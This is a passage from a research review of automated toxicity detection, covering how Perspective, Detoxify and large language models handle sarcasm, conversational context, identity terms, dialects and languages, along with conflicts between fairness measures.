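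Perspective failed almost completely on negation in HateCheck, but negation accounted for only 5% of its false alarms here and almost none of the other services'. Either the services had improved by 2024 or such sentences are rare in these datasets. In both cases, fixing negation would probably help a moderator less than HateCheck's figures suggest.

Among the misses, 19% to 28% were implicit hate, and another 8% to 15% referred to the target by a name the service apparently didn't recognise. Friendly words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" lowered scores, and the researchers blamed them for 4% to 9% of the misses. A service that has learned to associate some words with abuse has therefore also learned to associate others with goodwill, so a hostile remark full of pleasant words gets a lower toxicity score.

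These percentages are rough. The two researchers agreed only moderately when they sorted the same texts independently (a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.6). They were often unsure of the cause. They also thought that 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms were hateful and that 7% to 12% of the supposed misses weren't.

### Sarcasm, condescension and inside knowledge

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of implicit toxicity. In the first, people say something offensive outright but without toxic words. In the second, they say one thing and imply another. Condescension is often of the first kind and sarcasm of the second, and the second is harder for models to detect.

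In *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations*, Price, Gifford-Moore and colleagues (2020) asked 588 crowd workers to judge 44,355 comments from the website of the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail. The workers labelled 5.5% of the comments condescending, 4.3% sarcastic, 3.1% dismissive and 2.5% needlessly hostile. A system that detects only open hostility therefore misses much of what might put people off a discussion.

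The researchers then trained BERT on the labels and compared it with a single annotator. In each case, the votes of the other annotators set the correct answer. The AUCs were:

| Trait | One annotator | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Antagonistic | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Dismissive | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Condescending | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Sarcastic | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The comparison favours BERT because, as in the Wikipedia study, one person's yes-or-no answers produce many ties. BERT still did worse than a single annotator on sarcasm. It did much better on condescension and dismissiveness, which suggests that these have recognisable wording and that a model can learn them from suitable labels. A toxicity classifier's labels mostly don't record these traits. Perspective's toxicity scores were only weakly related to any of the traits except hostility and antagonism.

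A classifier is sometimes right not to flag a sarcastic comment, because much sarcasm is harmless fun. In Price and colleagues' data, comments labelled sarcastic were slightly less likely than other problem comments to have any of the other bad traits. A model that treated all sarcasm as toxic would miss fewer toxic comments but raise more false alarms.

To recognise sarcasm, a reader has to know what the writer can't seriously believe, and many insults depend on other knowledge from outside the text. *Data Science Kitchen at GermEval 2021* (2021), a report by a team in a competition that used Facebook comments from a German news programme's page, quotes an extreme example, a comment that means "a nice VW Golf diesel". Trained annotators had labelled it toxic, though nothing in the words explains why. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of communities around romance video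 games, found that the newer models it used still missed toxic expressions specific to a culture, and that insider slang made it hard to tell whom a comment was aimed at.

### Comments that depend on the conversation

The information a classifier lacks is often in the previous post. "Keep the hell out" sounds rude on its own, but not as a reply to someone asking for the title of a film. Neither Perspective nor Jigsaw's annotators see the surrounding conversation.

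Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, measured how much the surrounding conversation affects people's judgments of toxicity. They took 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and had two groups of crowd workers judge them, with three people from each group judging each comment. One group saw only the comment. The other also saw the discussion's title and the preceding comment. This second group had to say which of the two comments was more toxic, because workers in trials with longer extracts had tended to ignore the context.

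The annotators judged 11 of the 250 comments toxic without context and 16 with it. Nine were judged toxic only with context and four only without it, so the verdict changed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Two groups of three people would have disagreed about some of these comments even if both had seen the same information, and the study had no second group without context to measure how many. The researchers then had 10,000 other comments judged without context and a different 10,000 with it. The toxic share was 0.6% without context and 1.5% with it, which supports the finding that annotators judge more Wikipedia comments toxic when they see the context.

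In Civil Comments, seeing the preceding post lowered toxicity ratings more often than it raised them, whereas the Wikipedia study had found a rise. For *Context Sensitivity Estimation in Toxicity Detection* (2021), Xenos, Pavlopoulos and Androutsopoulos took 10,000 posts that had each been judged without context by about ten annotators, and showed them to five new annotators together with the preceding post. The share of annotators who called a post toxic stayed the same for 66.1% of the posts, fell for 24.2% and rose for 9.6%. When the researchers reduced these shares to toxic or non-toxic, 5.3% of the labels changed. They nevertheless describe the fall in toxicity as consistent with the Wikipedia study.

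The difference in the number of annotators accounts for much of this fall. Suppose one person in a hundred objects to a certain kind of post, whether or not they see the context. Ten annotators are about twice as likely as five to include such a person, so vote shares would fall about twice as often as they rose even if context had no effect. The actual ratio was 2.5 to 1. Context may have made these posts look somewhat less toxic, but the effect is smaller than it appears from the raw counts, and the new annotators may just have been more lenient.

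A post's toxicity vote share could change a great deal when annotators saw the post it answered. "Oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" had a share of about 0.37 on its own and 0.8 when shown below a post that mocked someone called Don for being predictable. The share for a reply that accused another user of "innate bigotry and racism" fell from 0.7 to 0 when annotators saw the earlier post, which blamed a whole group of immigrants for damaging the environment.

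A third experiment, by Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023), in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, used 1,500 Reddit comments that moderators had removed. Moderators also remove comments for reasons such as being off topic, so many of these weren't toxic. The context was the title and image of the post that the comment answered. Separate groups of annotators judged the comments with and without it, and the researchers also divided the annotators by gender, political leaning or age, using a different batch of 500 comments for each division. For gender and politics, these are the shares of comments that a majority of each group called toxic:

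| Annotators | Comment alone | With title and image |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.6% | 55.7% |
| Men | 47.4% | 51.4% |
| Left-leaning | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Centrist | 23.4% | 31.0% |
| Right-leaning | 10.2% | 4.8% |

Showing annotators the context, a title and an image, raised the share they labelled toxic in four of the five groups but halved it among right-leaning annotators. It also reduced agreement. In the batch divided by gender, chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.36 to 0.20. The title and image evidently gave annotators more to interpret and disagree about. The rise in toxic labels is hard to attribute to the comments, though. Annotators who saw the context had to judge whether the sample as a whole was toxic, so a sample with a harmless comment and an offensive image could be labelled toxic.

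Early studies found little sign that context helps classifiers, even if it changes how people judge some comments. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier with and without the preceding comment, tested them on comments that annotators had judged in context, and found no evidence that the extra text helped. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) reports that in earlier work, models with context were no better than models without it, and sometimes worse.

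Part of the explanation is a lack of examples. Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked people to judge 10,000 comments in context. Only 151 were judged toxic, and only some of those judgments depended on the context. A model can hardly learn from so few examples how a previous post changes the meaning of a reply, and the thousands of previous posts that make no difference can mislead it.

Averaging over a test set also hides any improvement in how a model handles context. If 5% of the verdicts depend on context and a model learns to get half of those right, its accuracy rises by at most 2.5 percentage points. Xenos and colleagues ran Perspective on each post alone and then with the preceding post attached. Attaching it made no visible difference over all the posts, but it clearly reduced the error on posts whose vote share had changed by 0.2 or more. This could have happened without Perspective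 understanding the exchange, because most of those vote shares had fallen and a harmless preceding post may have diluted the score.

The same 5% matters more to a moderator, who mostly cares about the toxic comments. In the 250-comment study, nine of the 16 comments that were toxic in context had seemed harmless alone. A program that perfectly reproduced the verdicts of the annotators without context would agree with 94.8% of the verdicts in context, but it would catch only seven of the 16 toxic comments, and four of its 11 flags would be false alarms. These counts are very small, and chance disagreement makes the program look worse than it should. They still show that context can change few verdicts overall but a large share of those on toxic comments.

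*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) goes further and argues that context is part of toxicity, so a comment without an audience and a situation has no toxicity to measure. That seems too strong for a threat or a string of insults, which most people would recognise as toxic in any context, but it fits "Keep the hell out" well. A classifier that reads only the reply must give those words the same score whether they name a film or tell a newcomer to leave, so it will be wrong about one of the two however much data it learns from.

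Moderators may not need to see the whole conversation for every comment. Xenos and colleagues trained BERT to predict, from a post alone, how much its vote share would change in context. The model identified context-sensitive posts with an AUC of 0.80, possibly because short replies such as "NO!!" are clearly incomplete. A site could use such a model to decide when to show moderators the previous post, and researchers could use it to collect the context-dependent examples that their training data lacks.

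## Do they treat groups, dialects and languages equally?

Toxicity classifiers make more mistakes with some groups, dialects and languages than with others. Perspective and similar models have given high toxicity scores to harmless comments that mention gay people or Muslims, to friendly tweets in African American English and to ordinary German text. They have also missed insults that are common in India. Most of the detailed measurements predate 2025 and describe models that have since changed, but several of the patterns reappear in later tests.

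### How "gay" became a sign of abuse

An early Jigsaw model gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the mistake to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Bayes' rule turns these figures into the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

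P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay")

The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. Since about 9.6% of all comments were toxic, 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The same calculation gives 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "muslim" and 9% for "atheist". If the word "gay" were the only evidence available, a prediction of "toxic" would be correct more often than not. Long comments contain other evidence, but a short one such as "I am a gay man" contains little.

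Dixon and colleagues repaired the model by adding harmless text to its training data. For each of the worst-affected words, they added enough examples to bring the toxic share down to the average. They did this separately for short and long comments because toxic comments tend to be short. They needed only 4,620 examples, which they took from Wikipedia articles and assumed to be harmless. They checked 1,000 of them, and 99.5% were. For comparison, they trained another model with 4,620 random pieces of Wikipedia articles.

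They tested the models on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I hate all" followed by the name of a group, and added up how far the false-positive rate for each identity word was from the overall rate. The repair reduced this total by 29%, while the random text increased it by 5%. The AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments hardly changed (0.959, against 0.960 before). However, large differences between words remained, and the repair helps only with words that someone has thought to put on the list.

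### Three ways to compare scores

A single AUC can hide this kind of bias. Suppose a model gives eight comments these scores:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that mention gay people | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.90 |
| Other comments | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.65 |

Within each row, the model scores every toxic comment higher than every harmless one. But no single threshold separates toxic from harmless comments in both rows. At 0.55 the model flags a harmless comment that mentions gay people, and at 0.75 it misses both toxic comments in the second row.

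Borkan and colleagues proposed three AUCs that show where the ranking fails:

- The subgroup AUC is the probability that a toxic comment mentioning the group scores higher than a harmless comment mentioning the group. In the example it is 1.
- The BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") is the probability that a toxic comment from the rest of the data scores higher than a harmless comment mentioning the group. Here it is 0.5, because two of the four possible pairs are in the wrong order. A low value warns of false alarms about the group.
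- The BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") is the probability that a toxic comment mentioning the group scores higher than a harmless comment from the rest of the data. Here it is 1. A low value warns of missed abuse.

They used these measures to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, on which Jigsaw had used the repair. In tests on artificial sentences, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". The 0.43 means that the first model usually rated a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it. The subgroup AUCs were at least 0.98 throughout, so they showed almost no sign of the problem.

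The repair seemed less effective on real comments. Borkan and colleagues had annotators record which groups were mentioned in 450,000 comments, and found more bias in these than in the artificial sentences. The sixth model was better than the first on short comments but only slightly different on comments of all lengths. Jigsaw had added no harmless examples about black people, and scores for comments about them did not improve.

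These results are old, but identity terms were still a frequent cause of false alarms in Hartmann and colleagues' 2024 audit, *Lost in Moderation*. The audit quotes Detoxify's own documentation, which warns of bias "towards already vulnerable minority groups".

### African American English

A classifier can also penalise the way people write, even when they mention no group. Many, though not all, African Americans use African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. In this dialect, "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday" and isn't rude. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave the first version a toxicity score of 0.95 and the second 0.06.

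They then trained models on two widely used sets of tweets, Davidson's and Founta's. To sort the tweets by dialect, they used a program that had learned which words are typical of places with many black or many white residents. These are the shares of tweets that the models wrongly gave a toxic label:

| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
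| Davidson | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The Davidson model was more accurate overall on African American English (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%), even though it misclassified 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English. Such tweets were rare in this dataset. If they had made up more than about one in eight of the tweets in the dialect, these errors alone would have exceeded the model's overall error rate of 5.7%. The keyword search used to build the dataset evidently brought in many tweets in the dialect that annotators then labelled offensive.

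Sap and colleagues ran the Davidson model on other tweets. On average, it gave tweets in African American English a 38.7% probability of being "offensive", compared with 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English. The gap was smaller between users who had stated their race in a survey, at 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users. Dialect is an imperfect stand-in for race, so the larger gap doesn't measure the difference between black and white users.

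Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found similar gaps with simpler models. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, they trained a model on each of five datasets and ran the models on tweets by people whose vocabulary was typical of either black or white Americans. The model trained on Davidson's earlier data labelled 22.2% of the black-aligned tweets hateful or offensive, against 8.4% of the white-aligned tweets. Only one label, racism in one of the datasets, was clearly more common for the white-aligned tweets.

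### Bias or a real difference?

A higher flag rate for one group's tweets doesn't prove bias, because those tweets might contain more insults, or more swearing that most readers would find rude. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, and acknowledge that checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

Davidson and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by comparing only tweets that contain the same word. They chose a form of a racial slur that African Americans often use in a friendly way, and a common sexist insult. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed. Among tweets with the slur, for example, the model trained on Davidson's data called 57.8% of the black-aligned tweets hateful, against 64.5% of the white-aligned ones. It called nearly all the others offensive, so it flagged over 99% of both groups.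 The word itself triggered the flag almost regardless of who used it, which is still a problem for people who mostly use it among friends.

But these two words can't explain the whole gap. The slur appears in 2.25% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and the sexist insult in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the model flagged every tweet containing either word, the two words would account for only about three of the 14 percentage points between the groups. Other swear words and harmless features of the dialect may explain part of the rest. Davidson and colleagues also point out that the program that guessed race may have relied on some of the same words as the toxicity models, which would exaggerate the gap.

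Pairs of sentences with the same meaning are better evidence, because a difference in content can't explain a difference in score. One such pair is "I saw his ass yesterday" and its standard English equivalent, "I saw him yesterday." However, a few hand-picked examples can't show how often the error occurs.

The labels themselves are another possible source of bias, and Sap and colleagues tested this with an experiment. They showed 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of crowd workers and collected five judgments of each tweet from each group. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also learned which dialect it was probably in, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. For the tweets in African American English, these are the shares of "yes" answers:

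| Question | Tweet only | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first group are statistically significant except the one between 26.9% and 23.2%. Annotators who see only the text call more of these tweets offensive than annotators who know something about the writer, and a model trained on those judgments learns the harsher standard. The experiment doesn't establish which standard is right. The extra instructions may have hinted at the expected answer, and Sap and colleagues note that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may answer differently. Three quarters of the workers were white, and annotators' identity can affect their labels.

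Judgments by speakers of the dialect on a random sample of tweets would be more convincing than either study. The older labels are still in use. Both Zhang and colleagues and Dang and colleagues used the Davidson tweets as a benchmark in 2026, and a model can score well on that benchmark by reproducing the bias in its labels.

### Reclaimed insults and missed abuse

Members of some groups insult each other as a sign of closeness. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, draw on research into "mock impoliteness", the playful rudeness LGBTQ people use with each other to help them cope with hostility. They warn that tools that ignore this friendly intent can defeat their own purpose. Hartmann and colleagues cite the study as evidence that Perspective disproportionately flagged LGBTQ content. HateCheck had also found that models did badly on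 reclaimed slurs.

No list of words can solve this, because the same word may be a greeting from one person and an attack from another. Davidson and colleagues ask what a moderator should do when a white user directs the reclaimed form of the slur at a black user. A classifier given only the text can't detect that this has happened. Hartmann and colleagues want Perspective's successors to take account of who is speaking and to whom, but they acknowledge that a service would then have to hold more personal data about the people who are most at risk if it leaks.

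The same groups also get too little protection from real abuse. Perspective missed most of the politely worded attacks on groups in ToxiGen. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of German Telegram messages in which well-known antisemitic code words substantially lowered Perspective's scores. Flagging harmless comments and missing abuse both come from relying on vocabulary. A gay man's joking insult to a friend may get a high score, while a calm comment that gay men shouldn't be allowed to teach gets a low one. If a site lowers its threshold to catch the second comment, it will remove more of the jokes.

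### German text and Indian insults

Translation lets researchers compare languages while keeping the meaning roughly constant. Nogara and colleagues collected German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, machine-translated them into English and ran Perspective on both versions in late 2023. The median score was 0.132 for the German tweets and 0.012 for the translations. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, a site that removed everything scoring above 0.7 would have removed about ten times as many in German as in English.

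Machine translation may drop swear words, which would make the English versions milder. But when Nogara and colleagues translated Italian tweets into English, the scores hardly changed. They also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. Translation is therefore unlikely to explain the usual difference between German and English scores, but it may explain some of the difference for the rudest tweets, which are few and matter most at a threshold of 0.7.

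Two other findings point to a fault in the German model. Summaries of the same 12,279 Wikipedia pages scored higher in German than in English, although encyclopedia text is rarely toxic in any language. Perspective also kept returning the same few exact scores, which made up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries. Scores in other languages were spread smoothly. Neither umlauts nor any particular words explained the repeated scores, and outsiders couldn't inspect the model to find the cause.

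If all German scores are too high by a similar amount, the bias doesn't change their order, and a German site can compensate by choosing a higher threshold. The bias does more damage when someone applies one threshold to several languages or compares their average scores. Nogara and colleagues mention a study of the QAnon conspiracy movement that used Perspective and found German Telegram messages more toxic than English ones, a difference that could be real or could come from the model.

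English itself varies from country to country. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, give these examples of Perspective's scores for sentences relevant to India:

| Sentence | Score | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a Tamilian!" | 0.74 | "You are a Californian!" | 0.17 |
| A prayer for "muslims suffering out there" | 0.67 | The same prayer for "people" | 0.36 |
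| A complaint about "presstitutes" | 0.18 | The same complaint about "prostitutes in the press" | 0.71 |
| A Hindi obscenity, then "let it go!" | 0.10 | The English equivalent, then "let it go!" | 0.97 |

To find such words systematically, Ghosh and colleagues searched 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines for terms that were unusually common in the tweets Perspective scored as toxic. They replaced the word "person" with each term in 33 test sentences and grouped the terms by their effect on the scores. One group, which included "muslim" and "feminist", raised the scores of fairly mild sentences. Another group hardly changed any scores, although it included local political insults.

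They then asked 25 people in each country how offensive the words were. People in India rated the first group no more offensive than the second, which suggests that the model was wrong to score the first group higher. In Nigeria, however, people found the first group more offensive. It included "maggot" and "junkie" as well as "feminist", so the higher scores may have been partly justified there. An outsider who assumed that all these words were harmless would have overstated the bias.

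Newer multilingual tests also find that performance is uneven across languages, but English does not always do best. In HateDay, Perspective's average precision was much higher in French than in English, though differences in prevalence may explain part of this. The drop between two English datasets in Ren and colleagues' tests suggests that a low score in a new language may also have more to do with the labels than with the language. Many users will soon have fewer options, because Detoxify covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18.

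### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with perfect labels, a classifier usually can't treat groups equally in every sense. In Borkan and colleagues' data, 28.4% of the comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. (For heterosexuality the figure is 22.8%, so the topic seems to attract hostility whichever orientation people mention.) Suppose a model has a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5% at both levels of prevalence:

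| | Prevalence of 8% | Prevalence of 28.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Share of comments flagged | 10.2% | 23.5% |
| Precision | 55% | 85% |

The error rates are equal, but the model flags comments about homosexuality more than twice as often, and its flags are more often right. The precision formula, rearranged, shows why (r is recall, f the false-positive rate and π the prevalence):

precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × π / (1 − π)

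If a model has the same recall and false-positive rate for two groups of comments, but toxic comments are more common in one group, its precision must also differ, unless it flags no harmless comments or catches no toxic ones. To raise precision to 85% in the group with fewer toxic comments without losing recall, the model would need a false-positive rate of 1.1% for that group. Harmless comments about homosexuality would then be more than four times as likely to be flagged as other harmless comments. A site's operators have to decide whether equal error rates, equal precision or equal flag rates matter most to them.

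Measures that don't depend on the threshold can also conflict. *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels* (Nanda, Gowal and Uesato, 2021) used human labels for 46,232 comments from Civil Comments and more biased labels, produced by an imperfect model, for another 878,620. Models trained on all the comments and then trained further on the human labels had the best subgroup and BPSN AUCs. A model trained only on the human labels did best on a measure of how often a harmless comment that mentions a group scores higher than a harmless comment from the rest of the data. An unbiased model would score 50% on this measure, but all the models scored about 68%, so the best model's advantage was tiny.

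This measure is useless on its own because a program that gave out random scores would get a perfect 50%. Some distance from 50% may also be unavoidable. When a comment is ambiguous, a model's best estimate of the chance that it is toxic is higher if the topic attracts more abuse, so harmless comments on that topic will get higher scores too.

Who a biased score harms depends on how a site uses it. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that gives every comment containing "gay" a high score. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, people can't discuss gay topics there. If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" appear sooner and other comments are delayed. If the site waits until moderators have read the whole batch and publishes it at once, the bias may not harm any of the writers.

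## Do large language models judge toxicity more reliably?

Large language models can judge comments about as accurately as a classifier trained on thousands of labels from the same source, without needing those labels. There is less evidence for their other supposed advantages. In tests so far, they have missed much implicit abuse, made poor use of the previous comment, and often disagreed with each other about the same sentence.

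### Rules in a prompt

To have a language model judge a comment such as "Did you even read the report, you clown?", a site sends it a single text, called a prompt, containing an instruction, a written policy and the comment. The policy might allow readers to attack an argument but not to call each other names. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a set-up in which the prompt can also include the writer's profile and recent posts, and the model returns a verdict, a probability and its reasoning. Other systems add the thread to the prompt or have the model return a grade. OpenAI has released a model for this purpose, gpt-oss-safeguard, which anyone can download.

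A conventional classifier learns what counts as toxic from labelled comments rather than a written policy, so a site that wanted to start allowing mild name-calling would have to relabel comments and retrain the model. With a language model, the site could edit a sentence in the prompt, which contains the definition of toxicity, the rules for borderline cases and any worked examples. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a move from annotated datasets to prompts that guide the model directly.

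A site can't control everything that affects the model's verdict. The model's interpretation of "clown" still comes from its training, its developer's instructions take priority over the site's, and a commenter can hide instructions to the model in the comment itself. For these reasons, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a prompt can't guarantee that a model follows a policy, and that models should only assist human moderators. *Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even a minor change in a policy's wording can change the verdict on the same comment. Its own system stores past cases with their verdicts, and a site changes its policy by relabelling the cases.

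### Accuracy against human labels

For *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) had six students label 11,498 texts from five older datasets. They trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar small model, on about 10,000 of these and tested them on another 982, of which 47% were toxic. The large language models got no training on the dataset:

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
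|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the dataset | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| BERT, trained on the dataset | 79% | 77% | 79% |
| o4-mini | 78% | 71% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 72% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 70% | 85% |
| Perspective | 50% | 48% | 77% |

A gap of one or two points on 982 texts could easily be chance, so the best language models roughly tied with the small classifiers. All of them did far better than Perspective. Its threshold of 0.20, which the researchers chose on separate data, was so low that it flagged about three quarters of both the toxic and the harmless texts. For a site without its own labels, Perspective is the more relevant comparison, because the site couldn't have trained the RoBERTa model.

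The French results are similar. *TOXIFRENCH* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,388 forum comments, half of them toxic. GPT-4o-mini got 87% right and GPT-4o 84%, compared with 81% for CamemBERT, a small French model trained on the dataset's other 52,274 comments. Training also raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, from 77% to 87%, the same as GPT-4o-mini's.

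GPT-4o caught 99% of the toxic French comments but also flagged 30% of the harmless ones. Only 4% of the comments in the training set are toxic. If GPT-4o made errors at the same rates on that set, about 12% of the comments it flagged would be toxic.

GPT-4o-mini ranked first, but it had helped to make the labels. If it classified a comment as non-toxic, or rated it 3 or lower on a scale from 0 to 10, the comment was labelled non-toxic without further review. About 90% of the dataset was labelled this way, and a native speaker labelled the rest. Any toxic comment that GPT-4o-mini missed is therefore labelled non-toxic, so no model is penalized for missing it. Such comments are probably rare, since the automatic labels matched human labels on all 500 comments checked.

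GPT-4o dates from 2024, but newer models also flag too many comments. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same four-option question that the Civil Comments annotators had answered. Of the 60,668 comments sampled, 7.5% had been labelled toxic by at least half of their annotators. Haiku flagged 22% of the sample, including 65% of the toxic comments and 19% of the rest. Sonnet flagged 27%, including 75% of the toxic comments and 23% of the rest. Only about one in five of the comments each model flagged had been labelled toxic by the annotators.

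Haiku's chance-corrected agreement with the annotators was 0.24 and Sonnet's was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is what guessing would give and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers instead asked for a rating from 0 to 100 and flagged only the highest-rated 7.5% of comments, agreement rose to 0.31 for Haiku and 0.33 for Sonnet. Five smaller open models, which flagged the same share of comments, scored between 0.21 and 0.30.

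Yet GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.72 in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostile posts about AI. Its prompt included the researchers' definition of toxicity and their rules for borderline cases, and the 766 test posts had labels made for that study. Most Civil Comments labels rest on the votes of four crowd workers, and chance variation in so few votes lowers any model's agreement with the labels. The researchers chose GPT-5.4-mini because it did best on these same 766 posts, so the 0.72 is slightly inflated. Still, the contrast suggests that a detailed policy and careful labels may matter as much as the choice of model.

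### Implicit abuse

Language models seem better than Perspective at noticing politely worded hostility. About 40% of the TRuST test texts are subtle machine-written statements from ToxiGen, and accuracy was 20% higher on these than on texts written by people. But insinuations written by people may be harder to recognise than those written by a language model.

ToxiREX is a harder test because its comments come from real Reddit arguments. Schouten and colleagues gave GPT-4o sections of a thread and asked it to identify the toxic comments and what they implied. In English, its F1 score, averaged over the toxic and non-toxic classes, was 0.74. A smaller model, XLM-RoBERTa, scored 0.67, and random guessing in proportion to how often each label occurs would have scored 0.52. The gap between the two models is weak evidence about conventional classifiers, because XLM-RoBERTa was trained on labels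 that GPT-4o produced.

The researchers looked more closely at 47 English comments in which the annotators agreed that there was a toxic implication. GPT-4o's reading matched at least one annotator's for 23 comments, sometimes with small differences. It gave a different reading for ten and found no implication in the other 14. Real performance could be worse, because the researchers had used GPT-4o to select the threads, so abuse too subtle for GPT-4o to detect was less likely to be in the test.

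### Context

In Yue and Vance's study, Haiku mostly couldn't tell a hostile "you" from an ordinary reply, even though it could read the previous comment. It called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they". Among comments that the annotators considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without any form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. A single annotator, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10%. Changing "you" to "they" lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28% to 20% in replies that were deep in a thread and that nearly all the annotators had found harmless, so the difference isn't only due to ruder comments containing more "you"s.

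These false alarms are more common deeper in reply threads. With each further level of replies, the share of comments labeled toxic falls by 0.12 percentage points in the annotators' labels but rises by 0.93 points in Haiku's. The annotators had seen each comment alone, so Yue and Vance also showed Haiku the comment being answered. With that context, the gap between Haiku's trend and the annotators' among replies grew from 1.29 to 1.59 points per level.

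Xenos and colleagues' annotators, who had seen the previous comment, had judged 9,903 of these replies. They called only 1.2% toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original annotators, and their rate did not rise with depth either. Among people, seeing the previous comment strengthened the link between toxic comments and toxic replies. Haiku, however, flagged toxic replies slightly less often when they answered a toxic comment (69%) than when they answered a civil one (73%), as if the first insult made the second look milder.

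### Groups

Most of the newer systems raise fewer false alarms over identity terms. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences built from templates such as "All [group] are [phrase]", using 125 groups. The systems were Perspective, the moderation services of OpenAI and the French company Mistral, and four general models that have since been superseded: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. On friendly sentences without slurs, most systems gave average hate scores below 0.02, while Perspective and Mistral's moderation service averaged around 0.1. Perspective's high scores included friendly sentences about "stupid people" and white nationalists, so not all of its excess is bias against minorities.

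Protection from abuse was less even across groups. The same hostile phrases had an average score of 0.82 when aimed at groups defined by sexual orientation, 0.72 for disabilities, 0.58 for social class and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists. Many hate speech policies protect some of these groups and not others, which would justify part of the difference. The list of groups also includes slurs for some of them, which raise the scores.

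In TRuST, accuracy ranged from 41% to 100% depending on the model and the group. Some of these figures rest on very few texts (seven about Arabs and eight about Chinese people), so the extremes are unreliable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well and badly on much the same groups, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This may be because the two models share weaknesses, or because some groups' texts have doubtful labels. Neither study compared dialects, so neither can show whether language models still penalise African American English.

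### Consistency

Fasching and Lelkes found large differences between systems scoring identical sentences. Average scores for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For hostile sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's service averaged 0.42 and Mistral's 0.94. But the scales differ. Mistral's service appears to flag anything above 0.63 and OpenAI's anything above 0.40, so the two can give very different scores and still agree on whether to flag a sentence.

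Differences in scale can't explain every disagreement. For friendly sentences that used slurs for Black people, average scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the slur, and from 0.02 to 0.14 for OpenAI's service. Claude treated the slur as hateful whatever the sentence said about the group, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the praise. The researchers deliberately left a definition of hate speech out of their prompts. A written policy that covered slurs in friendly sentences might bring the general models' scores closer together.

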